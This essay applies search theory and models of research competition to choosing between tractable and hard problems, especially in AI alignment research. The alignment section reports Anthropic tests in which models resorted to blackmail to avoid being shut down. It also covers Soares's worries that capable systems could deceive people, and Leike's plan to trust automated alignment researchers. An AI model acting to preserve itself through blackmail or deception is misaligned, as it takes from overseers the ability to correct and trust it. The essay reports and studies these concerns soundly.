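Testing feasibility before doing the work can save much more time. Suppose a 20-minute check catches three quarters of the cases in which the hard task will fail, and never raises a false alarm. The team should do the check first, then the easy task, then the hard one. This cuts the average time from 246 minutes to about 155. There is no longer a reason to do the hard task before the easy one, because the check has already removed most of the hard task's risk.

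Checks can also reveal failure early when steps must be done in a fixed order. A researcher has to prepare a dataset before training a model on it, which may take longer than the training. But downloading a few thousand examples and reading some of them may show that the data are useless. In a system with several components, a researcher can temporarily replace a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real component would have been a waste of time.

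Steinhardt went from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months. This is one person's experience, and Steinhardt says other changes contributed. But the logic is sound for a project that needs all its parts.

### The hard bits of alignment

A well-known complaint about alignment research assumes that every part of the problem must be solved. In the 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares considers about a dozen research plans and asks whether each would help with one central difficulty, which Soares calls the sharp left turn. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to extend far beyond its training, and that its alignment won't. Soares compares this to human history. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but when people became capable enough, they invented birth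 control.

Soares thinks most of the plans would not address this problem even if they succeeded. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they are planning to deceive anyone. But making a very capable system reliably truthful requires a way to keep it aimed at a chosen goal, which Soares thinks nobody knows how to do even for a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Soares supports interpretability research but doubts that the tools will still work on a system that has developed its own concepts.

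The complaint is more about how effort is divided than about the order of work. Soares calls a solution to the central problem "necessary but not sufficient" and approves of work on other real problems, but thinks hardly anyone is trying to solve the central one. This corresponds to the top row of the table, where ten hours are spent under the lamp and none in the park. Soares predicts "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

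Within the hard part, though, the essay treats research agendas as alternatives. Soares doesn't expect any particular agenda to succeed, but would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred of them that had little in common. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 63%.

Having many alternatives can weaken the case for doing the hard part first. Suppose the team in the earlier example has several independent approaches to B, each of which takes 2 units of time and has a 20% chance of success. With three approaches, it should still begin with B, but only by a small margin. With four, it should begin with A, because it would spend much longer on B before finding out that none of them works. This changes only the order, since the project still fails if the team never gets to B.

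Soares's evidence is weaker than the logic. In the essay, Soares argues mostly with imagined versions of other researchers, admits to probably misunderstanding some of them, and gives no full argument that the sharp left turn will happen. If alignment keeps pace with capabilities, the part of the problem that Soares thinks everyone is neglecting may not exist.

### What easy results are worth without the rest

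The best order depends heavily on how much the easy results are worth if the hard part fails. In the example with A and B, finishing A was worth nothing unless B also succeeded. Suppose instead that A's result is worth $v$ to the team whether or not B succeeds. Since A succeeds 90% of the time, its effective cost falls from 1 to $1 - 0.9v$, and the team should start with A if $v$ is above about 0.83. If $v$ is above 1.11, A is worth doing even if B is hopeless.

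Methods that make present AI models more honest help the people who use them now. Someone who expects the hard part of the problem to decide whether humanity survives will think this benefit small by comparison, but it will matter more to those who think disaster is unlikely or comes in degrees.

Other researchers doubt that alignment has a single hard central problem. In medicine and computer chess, most progress comes from many small improvements that work well together, and each has some value without the rest. If alignment is like that, a field should judge each piece of work mainly by how much it adds for the effort it takes, and the rule for joint requirements doesn't apply. The usual answer is that these fields make steady progress because somebody has already solved their central problem. That may be true, but people working in a field can't always tell at the time whether its central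 problem has been solved.

### Links that have to come first

Another reply is that the problem does have a hard part, but no one can attack it yet. ChatGPT was a refined version of GPT-3, which was largely a bigger GPT-2, which built on earlier work on how neural networks process text. A researcher who set out to build ChatGPT directly in 2014 would have had nowhere to start. If the hard part of alignment also needs ideas that no one can develop yet, researchers have to begin with the parts they can solve and check from time to time whether the hard part has become tractable.

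In the example with the tool, this is correct. The team should start with a step that can't fail, because B is impossible without it. But the team knew that the tool led to B. The history of ChatGPT picks out the links that held and leaves out the projects that led nowhere, and almost any easy project could be the first link in some chain. The argument is much stronger for a researcher who can say which hard task the easy one would open up. (Easy work may also produce clues about where to look next, which is a separate reason for doing it.)

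In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes a series of problems with a definite next step. Leike agrees that the hard problem is unsolved. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models produce, and many current methods will stop working when they can't. But Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work on the rest, including how to align a superintelligence.

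Leike thinks this link is close. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Leike's colleagues and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In Anthropic's tests, fairly simple changes to training had also nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also judges most current models pretty well aligned. As both titles make clear, success with present models doesn't settle the hard part, because it is evidence about A and the dispute is mostly about B.

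Leike's plan avoids the problem of checking work that no human can follow only if people can judge what the first automated researchers produce. Leike expects that they can, since alignment research is their own field. But Leike also reports little progress, after much of a year's work, on tasks that are both hard and difficult to score, and research judgment may be such a task. One reader of the essay objected that human science catches errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The errors could be anywhere in the work, from the design of an experiment to the choice of what to plot, so people couldn't check for them all.

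If the hard part is telling good alignment research from research that only looks good, then it is in the first link of Leike's chain. Researchers can now test how well people tell the difference, with fairly little effort, by planting subtle errors in AI-written research and seeing how many of them human reviewers find. That test should come early under Steinhardt's rule, because a bad result would keep the field from relying on a plan that can't work.

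## What searching in the light can teach about the dark

Planting errors in AI-written research to see how many the reviewers catch is worth doing because the result could change what researchers do next, even though it doesn't make any AI system safer by itself. People often defend tractable work in the same way, saying that it probably won't contain the answer but will help them find it elsewhere. The drunkard could also defend his search this way if something under the lamp might show him where in the park he dropped his keys.

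### When a clue is worth the time

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Suppose a searcher can choose among several plans $a$, and can first run a test with possible results $s$. If $u$ is the payoff, the value of the test is

$$V=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[u\mid a,s]\;-\;\max_a E[u\mid a]$$

The first term is the payoff he expects if he sees the result and then picks the best plan. The second is the payoff he expects if he picks without seeing it. $V$ can't be negative before the cost of the test is subtracted, because he can ignore the result. It is zero if the same plan is best whatever the result, since both terms are then the expected payoff from that plan.

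Now suppose the man never walked under the lamp, so his keys can't be there. There is an 80% chance they are in the park and a 20% chance they are in the bar, which is locked. Ten hours in the park would find them 51% of the time. But the ground under the lamp is muddy, and if he spends an hour studying the footprints there, he may learn which half of the park he walked through. Beforehand, he thinks the two halves are equally likely. He can search half the park twice as fast as the whole, so his detection rate in the right half is 0.2 per hour instead of 0.1.

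If the footprints always point to the correct half, he spends his remaining nine hours there and finds the keys with probability $0.8\,(1-e^{-1.8})\approx 0.67$. If they are worthless, he has lost an hour, and his chance falls to 0.47.

Most clues are somewhere in between. Say the footprints are right with probability $r$. He should start in the half they point to and, unless $r$ is above about 86%, give some time to the other half as well. By the usual rule, he ends with the same index in both halves, so $r e^{-0.2y_1}=(1-r)e^{-0.2y_2}$. The product of these two quantities is $r(1-r)e^{-1.8}$, so each is the square root of that, and his chance of finding the keys is

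$$0.8\left[1-2\sqrt{r(1-r)}\;e^{-0.9}\right]$$

| Chance that the clue is right | Chance of finding the keys |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 67% |

The hour under the lamp is worth spending only if the footprints are right more than about 71% of the time. Footprints that are right 60% of the time are hardly better than none. If the man trusts them completely and never searches the other half, the threshold rises to about 76%.

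The longer a clue takes to study, the more accurate it has to be. If the footprints took two hours to study, they would have to be right 79% of the time, and if they took three hours, 84%. If they took five hours, even a perfect clue would give no advantage, because searching half the park for five hours is no better than searching all of it for ten.

Some clues change what the man believes without changing what he should do. Suppose he already thinks the north half is nine times as likely as the south, and he has one hour left. A passer-by, who is right 70% of the time, offers to tell him which half the man walked through. If the passer-by says south, the odds for the north fall from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1, but he should still spend the whole hour in the north, so the answer doesn't help him. With nine hours left, he should spend some time in the south if the passer-by says south, but getting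 the passer-by's answer would still raise his overall chance of success by well under one percentage point.

### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce applied this kind of reasoning to science in 1879, long before anyone used it to look for submarines. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), Peirce asked in a short note on the economy of research how to divide effort among several problems. His answer was to divide it so that every problem ends with the same "economic urgency", meaning the benefit from a little more work on it. This is essentially the rule Koopman derived for naval search.

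*§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online extract from Peirce's collected papers, gives the same procedure for choosing studies that the man used for the lamp and the park. Peirce added that knowledge which leads to other knowledge is more valuable in proportion to the trouble it saves. A clue that always identifies the correct half of the park is therefore worth the five hours it saves in a ten-hour search.

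In another of Peirce's examples, in *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, a man called Phoenix surveys the road from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores. He measures one part of the distance at great expense and with absurd precision, and takes the other from a driver's guess. If the guess was typically off by 500 yards and the measurement by 10, the total would be off by about 500.1 yards, and a perfect measurement would reduce that only to 500. Precise work on the easy part of a problem can be nearly worthless if the hard part is still a guess.

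Peirce's *On the Justification of Abduction* and the memoir outlines that accompany it give advice both for and against searching in the light. Peirce advised researchers to prefer hypotheses that would be easy to disprove if false, and not to waste time on questions where the facts are scarce and can't be gathered. But he also thought that, although trained people and their instruments should stay in their present fields, most new money should go to opening new fields, which would probably be more productive and remain so for longer.

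### Information that doesn't help

Not finding the keys in the light makes it more likely that they are somewhere else. Koopman's rule already accounts for this in determining when the searcher should move on, so this information isn't an extra reason to search in the light.

Information theorists measure uncertainty by *entropy*, $-\sum p_i\log_2 p_i$, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Pierce's 1978 report for the US Navy, *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, discusses an example that Pollock published in 1971. The target is in one of three places, and the searcher has one look. The table gives the chance that the look finds the target, the chance that the searcher either finds it or then correctly guesses where it is, and the average information gained.

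| Place | Prior probability | Chance of seeing a target there | Finds it | Finds it or guesses right | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 0.47 |
| B | 30% | 40% | 12% | 72% | 0.24 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 18% | 60% | 0.15 |

Place A is perfectly lit and unlikely to hold the target. Looking there gives about three times as much information as looking in C, but it is the worst way to find the target. Suppose the searcher has two looks. If the searcher looks in A first and finds nothing, the best second look is in C, where the searcher would have started anyway, so the information from A doesn't improve the decision. Looking in A and then C finds the target 28% of the time, while looking in C twice finds it 31% of the time.

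According to Barker's theorem, the search most likely to find the target also leaves the searcher most uncertain if it fails. The theorem holds for an exponential detection function, and Barker (1977), in *Information Theory and the Optimal Detection Search*, also proved that only exponential functions have this property. Pierce's statement of the theorem assumes the same function in every place. Pierce describes the best search as using up the searcher's prior information as fast as possible.

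When some places are better lit, a failed search can leave the searcher fairly sure where the target is. In the original example, the best plan keeps the chance that the keys are in the park at 10/11 once the man has begun searching there. That is a lot of information, but his plan already makes full use of it. For a field to learn more than "not here" from tractable research, the results have to be connected in some other way with what is in the dark.

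### When similar places have similar contents

One such connection is similarity, as when a house-hunter who likes one house looks at others nearby. Weitzman's rule for Pandora's boxes assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should first open a box that would reveal a lot about the others, but he saw no simple rule for this except in the most elementary cases.

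There is still no general solution, because each find can change the prospects of every place not yet searched. Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026) proved a partial result in *Space Exploration*. In their model, places lie along a line, the prizes in neighbouring places can differ only by a limited amount, and every look costs the same. The searcher keeps the best prize found. They showed that the searcher should never look where the prize is certain to be worse than the best so far, even to gain information.

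Suppose neighbouring prizes differ by at most 10 cents and the best so far is 60 cents. If the searcher finds 20 cents at position 50, the prizes at positions 47 to 53 can't be more than 50 cents, so there is no reason to look at any of them. Looking at position 54 is better than looking at position 52, for example, because it has the same price, gives at least as much information about the positions that could still hold a better prize, and might itself match the best prize.

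This argument against going to the lamp only for clues depends on every look taking the same effort, but the drunkard looks under the lamp because looking there takes less. The argument also depends on what the searcher knows about the pattern of prizes.

*Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2025) gives an example of a different pattern. The searcher knows quality follows one of three curves, each peaking in a different place. At a fourth place, the three curves have different heights, all below their peaks. One look there identifies the curve, so the searcher can reach the peak in two looks, while trying the peaks one after another might take three.

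Malladi judges plans by their worst case. If the three curves are equally likely, both plans take two looks on average, so the clue saves nothing by that measure. With ten such curves, trying the peaks in turn would take 5.5 looks on average, while using the clue would still take two. Even with three curves, the clue is worth having if the fourth place is better lit and so takes half as much effort to search as each of the others.

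Malladi and colleagues also tested how people search when places are related. They recruited 2,497 people online to play 25 rounds of a game with 100 positions, hidden prizes of up to a dollar, and a charge of 5 cents per look. Before playing, some people learned that neighbouring prizes could differ by at most 10 cents, and others learned that the limit was 5 cents. In these two groups, players moved an average of 34 positions away after finding less than 20 cents, and 3 positions after finding more than 80 cents. Across all versions with related prizes, 3.7% of looks were in places that couldn't match the best prize so far, less than a third of the rate for random searching.

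So people can use this kind of information well when someone tells them how the places are related, but researchers in a new field have to guess. In another version of the game, the instructions said that any position could hold any prize, yet players still tended to move further away after finding a low prize. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the players may have assumed a connection that wasn't there. This did them no harm because the order of search made no difference in that version, but a researcher who wrongly assumes that an easy problem resembles a hard one could lose years.

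*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) applies the idea of similarity to research. It places questions along a line and assumes that their answers follow a Brownian path, a curve that wanders at random, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers. It values knowledge by how much it improves people's decisions. A discovery very close to existing knowledge adds little, and one very far away reveals little about the questions in between, so the most valuable discoveries are a moderate distance from what people already know.

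Suppose people know the answer to the question at position 0 and want the answer to the one at position 4. The variance of their best guess, a measure of its uncertainty, is 4. If researchers take a small step and find the answer at position 1, the variance falls to 3. If they instead find the answer at position 8, which is beyond the question they care about, it falls to 2, because they then know the answers on both sides. A discovery beyond position 4 would have to be as far out as position 16 to help as little as the small step.

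Work in the dark can also guide work in better-lit places. Carnehl and Schneider find that a patient funder may do well to pay for research further from existing knowledge than seems worthwhile in the short run, because it makes later work on the questions in between more productive. This result holds when research is neither very cheap nor very expensive, and it assumes that researchers could answer the distant question.

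### "Start under the streetlight, then push into the shadows"

Many people who argue for tractable research accept that the answer is probably in the dark. They say researchers should start under the streetlight and collect clues there before searching the dark. Mathematicians have long followed similar advice from George Pólya, who told students stuck on a problem to try a related, easier one first.

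The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, began with global health, where there were many randomised trials, although its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said in 2013 that the best opportunities for donors were probably elsewhere. Even in this well-lit area, the evidence was worse than it looked. A major study had estimated that one treatment for parasitic worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. In 2011 GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind this figure, and correcting them raised the estimate about a hundredfold.

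This is a good clue because it applies to decisions well outside global health. If experts can be wrong by a factor of a hundred where the data are good, a donor should check such estimates carefully everywhere and rely on them less where checking is impossible. GiveWell also left the light by setting up a project to look at causes with weaker evidence. If it had started there, it might have learned the same lesson, but its mistakes would have been harder to notice.

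The other example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2013 was asking how an AI system could keep its intended purpose after repeatedly modifying itself. The question was too vague to work on directly, so MIRI replaced part of it with a mathematical one about an idealised agent that will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. Such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson approvingly calls this kind of replacement "bait and switch", since he thinks most progress in philosophy has come from it.

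The new question let MIRI state several precise problems and recognise when it had solved part of one. It is harder to say what the answers revealed about the original question. Today's AI models don't choose their successors by formal proof, so any inference from the idealised agent to a real system depends on several doubtful steps. If there are three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only about half.

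A good clue helps only if researchers act on it, and they may have reasons to stay in the light. Someone who sets out to solve a famous problem may turn to an easier one for practice, find that it brings more publications, and forget the original problem. Peirce saw this difficulty in 1879, when he ended his note on the economy of research by remarking that its theory assumes the aim is to find the truth. He wrote that the economics are entirely different when the aim is personal distinction, and added drily that people doing that sort of investigation seemed to understand this well enough.

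The precise version of a question may also leave out what mattered. In the 1980s, doctors began to give heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, because patients with steady heartbeats were more likely to survive. The drugs steadied the heartbeat, but they also killed people, about 56,000 a year by an estimate that the science writer David Freedman reported in 2010. It was reasonable to begin with the heartbeat, which is much easier to measure than long-term survival, since trials that follow patients for years are slow and expensive. The mistake was to assume that a drug that steadied the heartbeat would also help patients survive.

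Precise puzzles can also stop being useful. Philosophers have published dozens of papers on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which asks what someone should believe on waking if she may have been woken before and forgotten it. The first few papers probably helped people working on general theories of rational choice by giving them a clear case to explain, but most of the later ones probably did not. Researchers could instead collect many vague questions and look for one idea that answers them all, but such ideas are rare, and nobody knows how to produce them on demand.

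Karnofsky once suggested that it may often be best to stay under the streetlight. He argued that researchers should study what they are good at studying, because the benefits often turn up in unexpected places. For instance, the people who developed the internet may have done more for political engagement than people who studied political engagement. Unlike the argument about clues, this one assumes that there are other things worth finding in the light, so it doesn't help someone who needs to find one particular thing.

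### Building a better lamp

A clue narrows down where to look. A searcher can also spend time on making the dark place easier to search, and it is simple to work out how much time that is worth. With Koopman's formula, the chance of finding a target that is there depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the hours of searching. A search that takes $T$ hours at rate $w$ therefore takes only $Tw/w'$ hours at a higher rate $w'$. The improvement saves

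$$T\left(1-\frac{w}{w'}\right)$$

hours, and this is the most the searcher should spend on it. Doubling the rate is worth up to half the search, a tenfold increase up to 90% of it, and a hundredfold increase up to 99%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings. The limit also grows in proportion to $T$, so someone with ten years to search can afford to spend ten times as long on a better instrument as someone with one.

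The limit is lower if the searcher has somewhere else to look. If the darkest park were the only place to search, and the man had ten hours, it would be worth spending up to nine of them fetching the torch that made the park ten times easier to search. If he can also search under the lamp, it is worth spending only up to about 7.4 hours, because he could use that time to search there instead.

Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, worked out how to combine searching with improving the detection rate when the rate rises gradually with the effort spent on improving it. If the aim is to find the target by a deadline, the searcher can do no better than to finish all improvements before searching, since an improvement helps only the searching that comes after it. He should improve the detection rate only in places he is going to search.

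With a single place, the best plan follows from a short calculation. Suppose the rate starts at $b$ and rises by $a$ for each hour of improvement. After $C$ hours of improvement, the searcher has $T-C$ hours left at a rate of $b+aC$, and the product of the two is largest when

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\left(T-\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

If $T$ is less than $b/a$, the man should start searching at once. Suppose the detection rate in the park is 0.1 per hour and each hour of clearing brush adds 0.05. With less than two hours, he shouldn't clear any brush. With ten hours, he should clear brush for four, which triples his detection rate, and search for six. This raises his chance of finding the keys from 51% to 67%, the same as with the perfect clue.

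Nakai's example has two equally likely places. The first starts with a detection rate of 1 and gains 3 for each unit of time spent improving it, and the second starts at 2 and gains 2. With 0.6 units of time, the searcher shouldn't improve either place. With 1 unit, he should spend a little under a tenth of it improving the first place, which is darker but easier to improve. With 3 units, he should improve both, which raises his chance of success from 87% to 94%.

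Unlike Koopman's plans, these plans depend on knowing the deadline. In Nakai's example, the best plan for 0.9 units of time gives slightly more searching to the second place than the best plan for 1 unit does, so the shorter plan isn't the beginning of the longer one. And if the man expects ten hours but it starts to rain after four, he has cleared a lot of brush without looking for his keys at all.

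The model also assumes that the searcher knows how much each hour of work will improve the light. But a research group that builds a new instrument may find that it doesn't work, or that it works only on the easy cases the group already had good methods for.

### Questions for anyone who says that tractable work is informative

Suppose a research team studies how small AI models represent false statements. Small models are cheap to experiment on, and the team says the work will show how to catch large models lying. The team may well be right, but researchers could easily make a similar claim about almost any project, so it helps to ask for details.

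The team should be able to state a prediction that a test could show to be false, such as "a lie detector built on small models will still work on models ten times as large." "We will understand deception better" is too vague to test.

Somebody should then do something different depending on the answer. If the detector still works, the team might go on to larger models, and if it doesn't, it might drop the method and move its people to another. If it would carry on with the same work in either case, the result has no value as a guide to that decision, however interesting it is. (The detector may of course be useful in itself, but then it is a find and not a clue.)

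The team should also estimate how reliable the clue is, since it may test models ten times as large when the models that matter are a thousand times as large. The man with the footprints had to be right 71% of the time for them to be worth one of his ten hours, and a team that spends three years out of ten on a clue would have to be right about 84% of the time. These figures come from an invented park, but they suggest that a slow, weak clue is often worse than none.

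Research that leads to useful discoveries doesn't always pass these tests in advance. Peirce gave the example of Lord Rayleigh, whose slightly more accurate measurement of the density of nitrogen led to the discovery of argon. Nobody could have predicted that result, and a field that funded only work with a predictable use would have missed it. But most small improvements in accuracy lead to no such discovery, so researchers who rely on such luck should say so, and compare their chance of it with the chance of a lucky find in the dark.

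Finally, the result has to arrive before the decision is made. If a company will choose its safety methods in two years and the experiments on small models will take three, those experiments can't affect the choice, but a rougher one that takes six months might.

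## What happens when many people search at once

A funder who could assign every researcher to a problem might follow the plans described so far. In most fields, though, researchers choose their own problems, and choices that make sense for each person can produce a poor search overall.

### Ten people with the same plan

Suppose ten friends each spend an hour looking for the man's keys. As before, the keys have a 20% chance of being under the lamp and an 80% chance of being in the park, and the detection rates are 1 and 0.1 per hour. Each friend follows the best one-hour plan for someone searching alone, which is 55 minutes under the lamp and then five in the park. Together they spend 9.2 of their ten hours under the lamp and have a 26% chance of finding the keys.

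With Koopman's formula, only the total time in each place matters, so ten people searching for one hour each can do as well as one person searching for ten hours. If two of them search under the lamp and eight in the park, they find the keys 61% of the time.

The friends are right about the lamp, but all ten have planned as if they were the first to search there. The first person to spend an hour under it raises the group's chance of success by almost 13 percentage points, while the tenth raises it by less than a hundredth of a point.

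They would do much better if they competed. Suppose the man offers a reward to whoever finds the keys, and the friends can see how crowded each place is. They will probably end up with three people under the lamp and seven in the park. Each person under the lamp then has a 6.3% chance of winning, and each person in the park has a 5.8% chance. A fourth person under the lamp would have only a 4.9% chance, so nobody wants to move. The group finds the keys 59% of the time, almost as often as with the best plan.

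There is still one person too many under the lamp. The third person there raises the group's chance of success by 1.7 percentage points, but would raise it by 3.8 in the park. But that person gets a third of the chance of winning under the lamp, mostly by reducing the other two people's chances.

### Credit for being the only one

Researchers often can't see what others are working on until they publish. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) examines which rewards would spread people out best in that case. In their model, each person picks one site without knowing what the others have picked, and the group gets the value of every site that at least one person visits.

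Suppose two researchers can each solve one of two problems, worth 10 and 6. If they can't coordinate, their best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how they are rewarded.

| If both solve the same problem | Chance that each picks the larger problem | Average value to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Both get full credit | 100% | 10.0 |
| They split the credit | 88% | 11.3 |
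| Neither gets any credit | 63% | 12.3 |
| Each loses half the problem's value | 54% | 12.1 |

A planner would send one researcher to each problem and get 16. Without a planner, the third rule works best, and Collet and Korman prove this for any number of people and any values. A harsher penalty drives people away from the best problems too often. Full credit for everyone can be extremely wasteful. If a hundred people choose among a hundred problems of nearly equal value, they all pick the one slightly better than the rest.

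Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*, studied a version with several rounds and a single target hidden in one of many boxes. Suppose $k$ people search under the third rule, and each has settled on a plan that they can't improve by changing it alone. Their chance of success is then at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of what a planned search would achieve. That is 75% for two people, 65% for ten and about 63% for a very large group. No other reward that treats everyone alike guarantees more.

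A planned search also has a weakness that an uncoordinated one avoids. If a planner assigns each box to one person and someone drops out, nobody searches that person's box.

### When a good find narrows the search

Scientists who come second lose much less than they would under the best rule. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first. They found that accurate information can make a group worse off when people can copy each other's finds and still get the full reward.

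In the model, people choose among several projects over two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how common each value is, but not which projects have it. They choose in turn and see what others have chosen. After the first period, they all learn the value of every project that someone chose, so in the second period they can move to the best one. Each person earns the total from both periods.

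One example in the paper has five people and five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. If nobody has any data, the five people try five different projects, because all the projects look the same and nobody loses anything by trying a new one. They then all move to the best one. Each person earns 14.6 on average, and the group finds a project worth 15 about 67% of the time.

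Suppose a database correctly shows that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth only 3.6 on average, so someone who tries one gives up an average of 2.4 in the first period. In return, they have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would earn them 9 more than the known project in the second period. That chance is worth only 1.8, so it is better to take the 6 twice. Everyone does this, so each person earns 12 and nobody finds a project worth 15.

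The five people could have used the database well. The first person to explore would give up 2.4, but the discovery would be worth an average of 1.8 to each of the five, or 9 in total. If four of them explored and the fifth took the 6, the five would earn an average of 15.4 each. But each would rather let someone else explore and then copy the result, which economists call free-riding.

The harm depends on fairly particular numbers. If we vary only the chance of a 15 and adjust the chance of a 0 to compensate, the database leaves this group worse off than having no data when the chance of a 15 is between about 14% and 22%. Below that range, the sure 6 is worth more than what the group would have found without the database, and above it, people explore anyway.

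Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment. In the main version, 120 people played in groups of five, and each group chose among five mountains that hid topazes, rubies or diamonds. Each mountain had a 20% chance of holding rubies and a 20% chance of holding diamonds. In some games the players saw what one mountain held before they started.

| Shown at the start | Hidden mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
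|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Groups that saw a ruby earned more in the first period than groups with no data and less in the second, as they would if people were free-riding. Their total earnings were about 5% lower. But people explored much more than the model predicts. With these payoffs, nobody should have tried a hidden mountain after seeing a ruby. More risk-averse players were less likely to explore, so risk aversion may explain part of the effect.

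Competition also weakened the effect of seeing a ruby. In another version, only the first three people to choose a mountain were paid for it, and seeing a ruby cut exploration by 20 percentage points instead of 39. When only the first person was paid, seeing a ruby made no difference to exploration.

### The search for disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for this effect in medical research. Tangier disease causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. But the disease comes from mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which scientists did not identify until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

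Two cases prove little, so the team collected data on 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019 and graded each gene by the strength of the evidence linking it to a disease. They compared diseases whose best gene by 2000 was only moderately promising with diseases whose early genes all looked weak. According to their abstract, a moderately promising start made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely. In their main table, the difference is 10.5 points, with a delay of 1.7 years. The difference is 16.5 points for the quarter of diseases studied by the fewest scientists.

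These comparisons could mislead if diseases with a moderately promising early gene were harder to begin with. To address this, the team relied on the fact that scientists can study some human genes cheaply in mice. Papers on those genes appeared about 2.6 years earlier than papers on other genes. Many of the genes shared with mice are moderately promising for some diseases (7 of 27 for Tangier disease), but few are for others (2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome). Simply because mice are convenient to study, researchers working on the first kind of disease were more likely to come across a moderately promising gene early.

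This method gives a much larger estimate, a drop of 60 percentage points. But the comparison group now includes diseases for which scientists had already made the breakthrough by 2000, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10.5 points. A more basic problem is that if more of a disease's mouse genes are moderately promising, fewer can be highly promising, and that alone could make a breakthrough less likely.

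The timing is perhaps better evidence. After scientists found a moderately promising gene for a disease, they explored about 24% fewer new genes per paper each year, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The delay also remained among diseases for which someone had found a strong gene by 2019, so diseases with no strong gene to find don't seem to explain all of it.

The evidence that competition helped is less clear in genetics. In the quarter of diseases with the most scientists, a moderately promising start had no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as elsewhere. The estimated delay was nearly the same in both groups, at 2.3 years with many scientists and 2.5 with few.

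Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend paying for maps of a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project, so that the data aren't concentrated in a few places. They also suggest delaying the release of moderately promising results. Such delays would be a large sacrifice for most fields to make on this evidence, since other researchers often need those results.

### Who joins a race

Competition can also attract the wrong number of people to a problem. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model a race in which the first scientist to solve a problem wins a prize $V$ and the others win nothing. Scientist $i$ has ability and resources $h_i$, and the problem has difficulty $d$. Joining costs $F$, and work on the problem takes time away from other research, at a cost of $x$ per unit of ability per unit of time. If everyone in the race has a total ability of $H$,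 the scientist's expected payoff is

$$(V-dx)\,\frac{h_i}{H}-F$$

In one of their examples, three scientists have abilities of 10, 5 and 4, the prize is 20, the difficulty is 5, and the costs are $x=1$ and $F=4$. The two strongest join. The third would lose 0.84 on average by joining, so stays out.

Whether this is good for society depends on how much society gains from an early answer, which the scientists don't take into account. Suppose society bears the same costs and discounts the future by 10% per unit of time. If the solution is worth 20 to society, the second scientist shouldn't join, because getting the answer a little sooner is worth about 0.2 and costs 4. If the solution is worth 1,000, all three should join, but the third still stays out because the prize hasn't changed. Scientists are therefore likely to crowd into problems that bring more prestige than an early answer is worth,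 and to neglect important problems that bring little prestige.

Publishing partial results can make this worse. In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, a problem has two equally difficult stages, with prizes of 60 and 30, and society benefits only when both are solved. If scientists can publish the first stage separately, the weaker of two scientists competes for the first prize and then leaves, because the second isn't worth the cost of joining. If they can publish only the complete solution, both stay to the end, and the value to society rises from 51.0 to 55.3. This result depends on the exact costs, since the weaker scientist would have stayed if joining the second stage had cost 5 instead of 6. In the same way, separate rewards for the easy part of a problem can leave fewer people working on the hard part.

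### Questions that are too narrow

In Carnehl and Schneider's model of research, which places questions along a line, researchers come one at a time, so they never crowd each other. They still choose questions that are too close to what people already know. The model has a level of uncertainty, $q$, above which people stop relying on a guess. A discovery at distance $d$ beyond existing knowledge is worth

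$$d-\frac{d^2}{6q}$$

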